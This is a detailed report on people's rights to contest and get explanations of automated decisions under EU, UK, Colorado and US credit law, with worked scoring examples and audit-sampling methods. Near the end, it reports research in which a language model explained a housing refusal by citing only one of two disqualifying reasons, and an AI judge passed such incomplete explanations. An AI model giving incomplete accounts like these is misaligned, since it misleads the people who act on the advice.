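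The draft also forbids using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. This prevents the most obvious way a review could become a formality, which is using the software to check its own decision. But it also rules out useful tools, such as a search tool that could help a reviewer find the relevant page in a 300-page medical file. A narrower ban, on any tool that scores the person or recommends an outcome, would prevent most of the harm.

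The draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, which could distort reviews. A deployer could reverse a few easy cases to look diligent, even though a reviewer who reads everything and confirms a correct decision has done her job just as well. The draft's record-keeping rules are a better test. The deployer must record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, and her written reasons. An auditor could use these records to identify a review that was only a formality, such as one where the reviewer confirmed the decision on Monday and the claimant's evidence arrived on Wednesday.

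Searching for the same error in other cases can help more people than all the earlier steps of the review. In the earlier example of 10,000 stopped payments, 400 were wrong and contests corrected 26. Suppose 300 of the other 374 resulted from matching people by name alone. One successful contest is enough to reveal that rule. If the city then checks every payment it stopped because of a name match without a date of birth, it can restore those 300 people's payments without any of them having to contest.

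### The rules and their time limits

| Rule | Deadline for the deployer | Who handles the contest | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Reply within two weeks of the request; correct within two weeks of the decision | Not specified | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | No number of days | Not software alone; qualified staff must supervise | In force |
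| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually one month, with up to two more for complex requests | A human | In force |
| UK, Article 22C | No number of days in the article | A human | In force; guidance still in draft |
| Colorado rules | Confirm within 10 days; finish within 45 | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Adopted, not final; enforcement on hold |

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Until a country does so, workers there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

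Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows full automation under some exceptions. Article 11 gives the worker a right to a review, even if software only supported the decision. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person the worker can discuss it with.

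The two deadlines in Article 11 run from different days. Suppose a platform decides on 1 March to close a courier's account, and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, two weeks after his request. But if closing the account infringed his rights, the platform had to correct the decision by 15 March, two weeks after adopting it. The deadline for correcting the decision can therefore pass nine days before the reply is due.

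The directive allows compensation in place of correction only where correction is impossible, so a platform might argue that it owes only compensation after 15 March, but that reading is weak. The deadline makes more sense if the platform is supposed to look for its own mistakes without waiting for complaints. A careful platform would recheck every account closure within the first two weeks.

Article 11 has gaps too, since it doesn't require the platform to reopen the account during the review or to give the case to someone new. It does require the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software. European Union law also protects workers from retaliation for complaining. If a courier shows a court facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

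The EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms to remove or hide content, suspend accounts or stop payments to creators. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and gives the same right to people who reported content and want to dispute the platform's response. The platform must handle complaints in a timely way and can't decide them by software alone. Human review could still be a formality, since one employee could nominally supervise thousands of automated answers an hour. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are mostly exempt from these rules.

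In Britain, deployers still have only draft guidance on the right to contest in Article 22C. The consultation on the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) closed on 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the draft advises deployers to offer the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell which people a decision affects significantly. For example, a bank that freezes accounts automatically may not know which customers have no other money.

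The right to contest a decision is no help to people when the deployer wrongly believes it doesn't apply. The ICO studied recruitment at more than 30 employers. Many described their software as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Applicants rejected this way would have had a right to contest the decision, but nobody told them about it. By contrast, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs.

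Colorado's law applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and public benefits if software had more than a trivial influence on them. Small organisations are not exempt. The attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the rules are not yet final, but keep the 10-day and 45-day limits and the ban on AI assistance in reviews.

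People in Colorado can demand a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the August draft, reasonableness depended on factors such as the harm, whether the deployer could reverse it, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. The deployer had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, the draft presumed a review reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the result. The second exception is risky because a deployer often can't know whether a review would change the result until it has done one.

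Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order has also paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The promise also leaves claimants unsure whether the state would act on a careless review, which is rarely intentional.

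### How many people contest, and how many succeed

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's insurance. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. People and software take part in these decisions, so the figures don't measure software alone.

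KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that insurers denied about 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

Users who contest decisions under the Digital Services Act succeed less often. Using figures supplied by the platforms, the European Commission has counted almost 50 million reversals through internal complaints systems since 2024, about 30% of the decisions that users contested.

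The difference between 82% and 30% does not show that insurers make more mistakes than platforms. A Medicare appeal may need a doctor's letter, so people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. Contesting a deleted post can take a few taps, so more people with weak cases try. If a deployer simplified its form and contests rose from 100 to 1,000, the share that succeed might fall from 80% to 30%, but the deployer would correct 300 errors instead of 80.

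A high overturn rate has other possible causes. Often the person supplies something new, such as a missing test result, and the first decision was reasonable given what the insurer had. Reviewers may also approve doubtful claims because disputing them costs more than paying. A deployer might refuse people freely, knowing that few will object. To tell these causes apart, the deployer should record why it reversed each decision: wrong data, a wrong rule, new evidence or a change of judgment. If most reversals rest on new evidence, it should ask for that evidence before deciding.

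The overturn rate covers only denials that people appealed. In 2023, people appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials, and 81.7% of those were overturned, which is 9.6% of all denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every other denial was right, to about 98%, if every unchallenged denial was also wrong. Appeals data alone cannot narrow this range.

Checking a random sample of decisions can show how often they are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine a sample of denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still high for people who need treatment, but it is far below the 82% of appealed denials that were overturned, though the sample comes from an earlier year and the experts used a stricter test than an appeal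 does.

### Estimating errors among people who never contest

In a hypothetical case, an agency stops 10,000 payments, 1,000 people contest the decisions, and reviewers find that 600 of those people were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,000 decisions, so anywhere from none to all of them could be wrong.

The agency can narrow this down by making an assumption about who contests. People whose payments were wrongly stopped have more reason to object than people whose payments were rightly stopped. If they are at least as likely to contest, the error rate among the 9,000 is at most the 60% found among those who contested. A stronger assumption would lower that limit.

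| How much likelier wrongly treated people are to contest | Wrong decisions in total | Wrong and never contested | Error rate among the 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 6,000 | 5,400 | 60% |
| 3 times as likely | 3,333 | 2,733 | 30% |
| 10 times as likely | 1,304 | 704 | 8% |

We can check the middle row by supposing that 3,333 decisions were wrong and 600 of the people affected contested them, or 18%. The other 6,667 decisions were right, and 400 of the people affected contested those, or 6%. People who received a wrong decision were three times as likely to contest it.

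Even the assumption in the top row can fail. If an agency wrongs someone because it has their old address, that person also never gets the letter. In Michigan, the state eventually overturned about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

A random sample removes the need for the assumption. Suppose the agency checks 200 of the 9,000 uncontested decisions against fresh evidence and finds 14 wrong. The best estimate is then 630 wrong decisions among the 9,000, though the true number is probably between roughly 380 and 1,030. On that estimate, the contests have corrected only about half of the errors. The agency should also recheck some of the 400 contests it rejected, because its reviewers may have got those wrong too.

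If each check takes 45 minutes, checking the sample takes 150 hours, and handling the 1,000 contests at the same pace takes 750. The agency can therefore learn how much its contest procedure misses by adding a fifth to the time it spends on contests.

### Who carries the burden

Requiring people to contest decisions one by one is hardest on those least able to do it. A claimant has to open the letter, understand it, find evidence and meet a deadline, perhaps while ill or looking for somewhere to live. Someone with the same case who speaks the language well and has time to spare is more likely to succeed. Individual challenges can also leave the cause of the errors in place, as the early tribunal rulings against Robodebt did.

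CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked Colorado to apply its law to fewer decisions, warning that unclear rules could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. If the number of reviewers is fixed, a narrower law might also help claimants facing serious harm, because reviewers would spend less time on low-stakes decisions. Two reviewers who spend 45 minutes on each case can handle about 20 a day, and if 15 of those concern small sums, a family facing eviction waits longer. But a deployer can review the eviction first without abolishing anyone's right to a review. Narrowing the law would also require someone to identify low-stakes decisions in advance, even though a €30 deduction that is trivial for one claimant may be a week's food for another.

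The best reason to keep individual contests is that people like Brandt know things that no audit of a deployer's files would reveal. Her letter also gave the city something specific to investigate, and later contests would show whether the city's correction had worked. Without a right to contest, she would depend entirely on the deployer's willingness to check its own decisions.

Contests are therefore worth keeping, but a deployer shouldn't rely on them as its main way of finding errors. It can take on much of the work of contesting a decision by collecting evidence the person can't get and reopening similar cases without being asked. Under the Platform Work Directive, representatives can also request a review on a worker's behalf, subject to national law. A union that handles forty account closures may notice a pattern that no single courier could see.

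A deployer can also measure how unevenly the burden of contesting falls. Suppose random checks find the same error rate among claimants who use an interpreter and those who don't, but only 3% of those who use an interpreter contest, compared with 12% of the others. Since a difference in error rates doesn't explain that gap, the deployer should check whether its letters, forms and phone line make contesting harder for claimants who use an interpreter.

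## Explaining a decision on demand

The EU and the United States both give some people a right to ask why a decision went against them. The GDPR requires an explanation of how the software used the person's data, while American credit law requires the lender's main reasons for refusing credit.

### The right to ask under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision with significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The organisation usually has one month to answer, the same as when someone contests a decision.

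If Nora Brandt had asked on day 4 why her payments were going to stop, the city could have taken a month to answer, until around day 34, more than two weeks after the payments stopped. A deployer that gives people two weeks to object should put the explanation in the notice or suspend the decision until it has answered.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what counts as meaningful information. A phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because software from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her more information, but the agency provided none,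 and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the agency can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. CK must be able to tell which of her data the software used, however complicated the software is. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If the phone company acted on a poor rating, the agency has to explain that rating, not the good score it sent her later.

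The agency had also claimed that the information was a trade secret. Austrian law generally let companies refuse access on that ground, but the Court ruled out blanket refusals. A company that claims secrecy must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This stops deployers from deciding for themselves what to withhold, but the process can take a long time. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the Court of Justice's judgment.

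### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers solely automated decisions. If the warehouse's clerk reads a worker's records carefully and then dismisses him, the worker may have no right under that article to an explanation of his score. Article 86 of the AI Act would help him, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output.

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text, the deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The warehouse would have to tell the worker that his file went to the clerk because of his score of 38, and what she then read and relied on. This duty applies only if the decision affects him significantly, in a way that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights.

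The right under Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure such as water supply and road traffic. EU and national law can make further exceptions, and the article doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed they must be or set a deadline for providing them.

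Its start date is uncertain too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the article in a separate chapter on remedies, so a deployer could argue either way about whether the postponement of the high-risk duties applies to it. A deployer that already has to answer GDPR requests would lose little by using the same procedure for Article 86 requests.

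### Specific reasons in American credit law

If an American lender leaves its reasons out of a refusal letter, an applicant who asks for them within 60 days must receive them within 30 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to be the main ones for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

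The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender should rarely list more than four reasons. If the software refuses the application, the reasons must come from the software's factors. If the software passes it and an employee then refuses it, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If a borderline score sends the application to an employee who refuses it, the reasons must come from both.

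However, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. Contestability gives the example of a job applicant, who has nothing to investigate if she learns only that the employer considered "employment information." If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record and ask whether the employer applied the requirement correctly.

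In May 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars on explaining credit refusals, along with 65 other documents. The first, issued in 2022, barred lenders from using "black box" algorithms that prevent them from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Latest CFPB Circular Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Credit Decisions* (2023). In the second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that ticking a reason on the sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and one of the main reasons for the refusal.

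The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and doesn't identify any mistake in either circular. The circulars were not binding, and the regulation behind them still requires accurate reasons, so a lender that can't work out why its software rejected an applicant still can't comply. However, the CFPB is less likely to take action against such a lender, because it also said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require.

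The CFPB then amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. None concerns the statement of reasons, but one may make some reasons less useful. The regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. An applicant who learns that her length of residence counted against her can still correct any error in her record, but she will find it harder to argue under this regulation that the factor is unlawful because it mainly excludes one ethnic group. Other regulators are still examining such factors. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

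Colorado will go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan or account and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

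### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose the car lender refuses Jonas Lind, an invented applicant. Its software uses this formula:

score = 40 + 2 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + 4 × full years in current job − 15 × missed payments in the past two years − debt payments as a percentage of income

An applicant needs 55 points. Lind gets 42.

| Factor | Lind's record | His points | Average points of people who just passed | Difference |
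|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Income | €2,400 | +48 | +50 | −2 |
| Time in job | 1 year | +4 | +12 | −8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −30 | −15 | −15 |
| Debt payments | 20% of income | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Total | | 42 | 57 | −15 |

A lender could give a rejected applicant a list of the main reasons for the decision. The CFPB commentary accepts a method that compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who passed by a small margin. For example, if an applicant is furthest behind on missed payments and then on time in their job, those are the main reasons. Debt can't be one if the applicant scored above that average on it.

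The lender could also tell him each factor's share of the score. Counting increases and decreases alike, the four factors moved his score by 102 points in total: 48 from income (47%), 30 from missed payments (29%), 20 from debt (20%) and 4 from time in his job (4%).

Or the lender could give him a counterfactual explanation. Each of these changes alone would have got him the loan:

| Change | New score |
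|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 57 |
| Five years in his job instead of one | 58 |
| Income of €3,050 instead of €2,400 | 55 |
| Debt payments of 7% of income instead of 20% | 55 |

All three explanations are true, though they seem to conflict. Income has the largest share, but it isn't a main reason because Lind earned nearly as many points for it as people who passed. Time in his job is a main reason despite having the smallest share, because people who passed had typically been in their jobs two years longer. The list of reasons shows where he scored lower than people who passed, the shares show how the software arrived at 42, and the counterfactuals show what changes would have raised his score to 55.

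Each explanation can also mislead. Lind might conclude from the 4% that the lender hardly cares how long he has been in his job, even though four more years would have got him the loan. The shares need plus and minus signs, or he might think his income counted against him.

The reasons a lender lists depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The commentary also lets lenders use all applicants as the comparison. Suppose all applicants average 64 points for income, 16 for time in their job, −6 for missed payments and −25 for debt. Lind is 24 points below average on missed payments, 16 on income and 12 on time in his job. If the lender names only two reasons, the second is now income. It would do better to name all three, since even a list of four is short enough to read.

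The income figure in the counterfactual is too high, because it assumes that his debt payments stay at 20% of his income. He pays €480 a month, which would be a smaller percentage of a higher income. A raise of about €485 would have been enough, not €650. A lender that changes one number at a time can therefore give people a harder target than they need to meet.

### Doing better next time, or showing that the decision was wrong

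Lind may want a loan next year, or he may want the lender to reverse this refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these aims require different information. *Recourse* means being able to get a better decision in future. They define *contestability* as having information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. The information doesn't have to prove a mistake, but it must show a serious enough possibility of one to justify a review.

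Huang and Grote start from the fact that many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, as the table for Lind shows. A person who wants recourse needs one about something she can change, such as her savings, while a person who suspects discrimination needs one about something that shouldn't have counted, such as her race, which she usually can't change. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both aims. The organisation chooses which one to give, and if it doesn't want her to find its mistakes, it could pick a true one that doesn't reveal them. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are a poor basis for contesting decisions unless people get further help.

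Suppose Lind missed only one payment, and his phone company recorded the other against him by mistake. With the correct record, he would have scored 57 and got the loan. Only one of the four counterfactuals could lead him to suspect this, and a lender that wanted to give practical advice would probably leave it out, because nobody can change a past payment. The lender might instead tell Lind to earn €485 more, and he would then look for a better-paid job when he should be calling his phone company. A lender can therefore hide a mistake even when it is trying to help.

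However, the same counterfactual can sometimes serve both aims. If the older missed payment drops out of the two-year count in three months, Lind can learn from "one missed payment instead of two" that he should wait if his record is right and complain if it is wrong. The two kinds of information differ most when the complaint is about a forbidden factor.

Lind also doesn't need a counterfactual to find a wrong record. A list of his data, with the date and creditor of each missed payment, would show him the mistake. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about Aisha, a hypothetical mortgage applicant whose bank has her debts wrong, and recommend that the bank ask her to confirm its records. Their argument therefore supports sending people their data along with any counterfactual.

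A list of data is less useful against discrimination. In one example, an applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have got an interview as a white man. This shows up only when both changes are tested together. With *n* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of changes to test: 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

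Software can run 1,023 versions of an application quickly, and the employer could report only the ones that changed the result, so this growth is less of a burden than Huang and Grote suggest. A harder problem is that the software often doesn't record race, so there is no entry for race to change. It may use postcode instead, which can stand in for race in a segregated city. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted still can't tell from her own case whether it shuts out one group, because that requires comparing the results of many applicants.

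### What to save when the decision is made

Suppose the lender refused Lind in March and raised its pass mark from 55 to 60 in April, and he asks for an explanation in May. With one fewer missed payment he would have scored 57, which was enough to pass in March but is now too low. If the lender runs his application again under the new rules, it will wrongly tell him that one fewer missed payment would have made no difference to the March decision. The lender needs the March rules to explain the refusal and the May rules to advise him on applying again.

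| What to save | In Lind's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they were, with source and date | Two missed payments, from a credit agency's file of 3 March | A later correction hides the reason for the refusal |
| Version of the software or model | The formula in use that day | Running the case again may give a different score |
| Thresholds and automatic refusal rules | Pass mark of 55 | The counterfactual may be wrong |
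| Score and points for each factor | 42, with 30 points lost for missed payments | The lender has to reconstruct the reasons later |
| Comparison figures | Average points of people who just passed | The lender can't show why it named time in job |
| Human steps | Nobody opened the file | The lender can't tell whose reasons to give |

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court drew up a similar list that included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice didn't require the agency to send her all of this, and most people would get little from it, but the list is a good guide to what a deployer should store.

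If an employee took part in the decision, the lender needs the same kind of record as it does for reviewing a contested decision. The employee should write down her reasons when she decides, since two months later she may not remember one refusal among hundreds.

Retraining a model can change its answers even if nobody changes the rules around it, so the lender has to keep the exact version that made the decision. If an outside provider runs the model, the contract should require it to keep old versions and report every change. Keeping these records means storing more personal data, which carries risks, so the deployer should restrict access to them and delete them once people can no longer ask about or contest the decision.

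### Complexity, gaming and secrecy

Under both EU law and the American regulation, a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision, although some critics say that modern models are too complicated to explain. A deployer can produce counterfactuals without understanding how a model works internally, by changing the inputs and observing the result. Listing the main reasons for a decision is harder if the model combines thousands of inputs, and the list needs separate testing to check that it reflects how the model reached the decision. A lender that can't give accurate reasons should use a simpler model.

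Critics cited by Huang and Grote also see a double standard, because we don't ask human decision-makers to explain themselves in such detail. Their criticism may be fair in some fields, but not in American lending, where an employee who refuses a loan must give specific reasons too. Some of these critics would prefer that independent bodies test the software. That would catch faults across many decisions, but it wouldn't tell Lind that his lender has an incorrect record of one payment.

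Gaming is a more serious worry. People who know the formula may change how they look on paper without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off tend to be better at this, so disclosure could widen inequality. The risk depends on the factor disclosed, and the information someone needs to correct a false record is of very little use for cheating. If Lind learns that each missed payment lowers his score by 15 points and starts paying on time, the lender gets a better customer. If he learns that income counts and invents some, the lender can catch him by checking his payslips.

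Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the software a limited number of "what if" questions, so that the organisation no longer chooses which counterfactuals people see. This would make secrecy a bigger problem. If the car lender answered with exact scores, five well-chosen questions would reveal its whole formula, one for a starting score and one for each factor. Answering only "loan" or "no loan" would reveal much less. A limit on questions also makes it harder to extract other people's data from a model, but it gives applicants fewer chances to find a mistake.

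### Whether people can use what they are told

A lay reader may understand an explanation and still not know how to use it. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's software predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation he gets is that the prediction would change if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. To object, he has to know that the prediction depends on low iron and that his illness makes low iron less likely.

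How useful an explanation is also depends on the person's circumstances. In one real case, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, had job applications rejected after personality tests. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition hadn't affected his work, so learning that a better test result would have got him an interview was useful evidence. Someone with the same test result but no such reports could do much less with the same explanation.

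They propose case workers who know the software and the law and can suggest what to ask. This may cost less than it seems. If the car lender refuses 900 people a month, 5% ask for help and each conversation takes half an hour, the case worker needs about 23 hours a month. The cost would rise if more people asked. People may not trust a helper whom the lender pays, so a consumer group or legal advice centre would be a better employer.

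Huang and Grote argue from cases and ran no experiment, so they can't show how many people would successfully contest a decision with such help. The experiments on reviewers don't measure this either, because their participants were doing a task with AI, not disputing a decision about themselves.

A deployer could test its own explanations quite cheaply by giving volunteers an invented refusal and a short account of "their" finances that contradicts one record in the file. One group would receive a counterfactual about income, and the other would receive the main reasons with the dated records. If 20% of the first group and 35% of the second spotted the mistake, about 140 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Some refusals should be correct, so that the deployer can also see whether an explanation leads people to contest correct decisions.

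## Checking that explanations are true and were given

Suppose the car lender answers Jonas Lind's request within a week, in plain language, and blames his income. The letter is prompt and clear, but it is false if the real reason was his missed payments. A checker therefore has to ask separately whether an explanation was prompt, clear and true, because an organisation can do well on one and badly on another.

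| Question | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the explanation arrive on time? | Compare the dates of the request and the answer | The affected person, for one request; researchers, with volunteers; auditors and regulators, with the organisation's logs |
| Does it contain enough? | Mark it against a scoring sheet | Anyone with the letter, though only someone who knows the rules can see that a reason is missing |
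| Is it faithful? | Rerun the decision, change the factor named as decisive, compare similar people | Auditors and regulators with access to the system; researchers, if they can query it |

Lind can check the dates himself and may recognise a wrong record. To find out whether the explanation is faithful, someone has to see what the software does with a different file.

### Requests, replies and logs

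A consumer group can send test requests without the lender's cooperation. It should recruit people the lender has refused, because an invented applicant would have to give the lender false information, which may be illegal. Suppose 30 volunteers ask for an explanation in the same words, half by post and half online. Within a month 21 get an answer, five get one late and four never hear back. The lender has failed nine of the 30, and its true failure rate for people like them is probably between about 15% and 49%. Volunteers may write clearer requests than most applicants, so the failure rate for other applicants could be higher.

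An auditor inside the organisation can draw a random sample, but should draw it from incoming letters, emails and call records, because a list of explanations sent leaves out requests that nobody answered. Where the lender owes reasons with every refusal, the auditor should draw the sample from all refusals. The deadline for answering a request runs from the day it arrived, even if a clerk opened it two weeks later.

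Test requests can also reveal gaps in the log. If 20 volunteers tell the auditor when they wrote and the log contains only 17 of their requests, the other three probably went unanswered.

National data protection authorities choose one topic a year to investigate together under the European Data Protection Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*. In 2024 they surveyed 1,185 organisations about the right of access to personal data, and two-thirds of the participating authorities rated compliance as average to high. This is only weak evidence about explanations, because most access requests are for copies of data, and an organisation that fills in a questionnaire about its own procedures may not know which requests it lost.

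### How many cases to check

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, the result supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 5%. To see why, suppose the lender really does fail in 5% of cases. Each case then has a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 59 are fine is

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, or just under 5%.

A clean sample would therefore be an unlikely piece of luck if the failure rate were 5%, and even less likely if it were higher. The general formula for the number of cases is

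n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate),

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence and a 5% failure rate it gives 58.4.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many decisions the lender makes, unless the total is small. A fixed share, such as the EDPS's example rate of 10%, is therefore less reliable. For the 900 applicants whom the car lender refuses each month, it gives 90 cases, more than enough to rule out a 5% failure rate if all are clean. For an employer with 100 rejections, it gives only 10 cases, and even if all are clean, the failure rate could be as high as about 26%.

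A single failure doesn't mean the failure rate is above 5%. A lender that fails only 1% of the time still has a 45% chance of at least one failure among 59 cases. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs 93 cases and should decide this before starting, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the result invalid.

The sample also supports a conclusion only about the whole group it was drawn from. If three of the 59 applicants used an interpreter, the auditor learns almost nothing about how the lender treats applicants who use one, and would need a separate sample of 59 of them to make the same claim about them.

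### Marking what the letter contains

To mark letters consistently, a checker needs a scoring sheet. This one is for loan refusals.

| Item | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We refused your loan on 4 March" | "Regarding your recent application" |
| Data | Each missed payment, with its date, creditor and source | "Information from third parties" |
| Main reasons | "Missed payments, and one year in your job" | "You did not meet our criteria" |
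| All obstacles | Every rule that would have led to refusal on its own | Only one of them |
| How long the advice holds | "Under the rules we use until 30 June" | No date |
| Next step | How to correct a record and reach a person | "Our decision is final" |

A letter that omits the data or the reasons should fail whatever its total score. Otherwise, a polite letter with a date and a phone number could pass without helping Lind understand the decision. Two people should mark each letter separately. If they often disagree on an item, it is probably unclear and needs rewriting.

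The item on dates is there because people tend to read more into advice than the lender intended. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation and assumes it will still be valid when she is two years older, which may not be true if the model is complex.

The item on obstacles is the easiest to overlook. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A language model given the rules and the application explained only that the assets were too high. This was true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

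This can easily happen under benefit rules because they often contain many separate grounds for refusal. Arunkumar coded the rules for seven systems, including food assistance, housing and student aid, and checked every possible combination of facts. In six of the seven, when two or more separate reasons applied, citing one correct reason left the person refused at least 95% of the time. These percentages are shares of possible cases, and real applicants may have several problems at once more or less often.

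Markers who check only whether the reasons are correct will miss explanations that are accurate but wouldn't lead to a yes if the person acted on them. An AI judge that was asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong AI judge that was asked whether acting on the explanation would work came close to the exact answer. Human markers should also ask whether a person who fixed everything in the letter would get a yes.

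### Rerunning Lind's refusal

To test whether an explanation is faithful, the auditor starts with a *replay*, running the application again with the inputs, software version and pass mark that the lender saved in March. If Lind scores 42 and is refused again, the records are at least complete enough to reproduce the decision. If he scores 49, the records are missing something, and no explanation based on them is reliable.

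When software gives different answers to the same input, as language models often do, the auditor should run the case many times. If a model refuses Lind in 70 of 100 runs, chance played a part in the original refusal, and a letter that presents the reasons as conclusive is misleading.

A successful replay does not show whether the lender's stated reasons are true. To check them, the auditor uses a *change test*, altering only the factor that the lender named as decisive and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose the lender told Lind that his missed payments were decisive. Before starting, the auditor decides to replace each factor with the average for people who just passed, which is one missed payment, three years in the job and €2,500 a month.

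| Change to Lind's file | Score | Result | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | Refused | The replay matches the decision |
| One missed payment instead of two | 57 | Loan | The factor the lender named was decisive |
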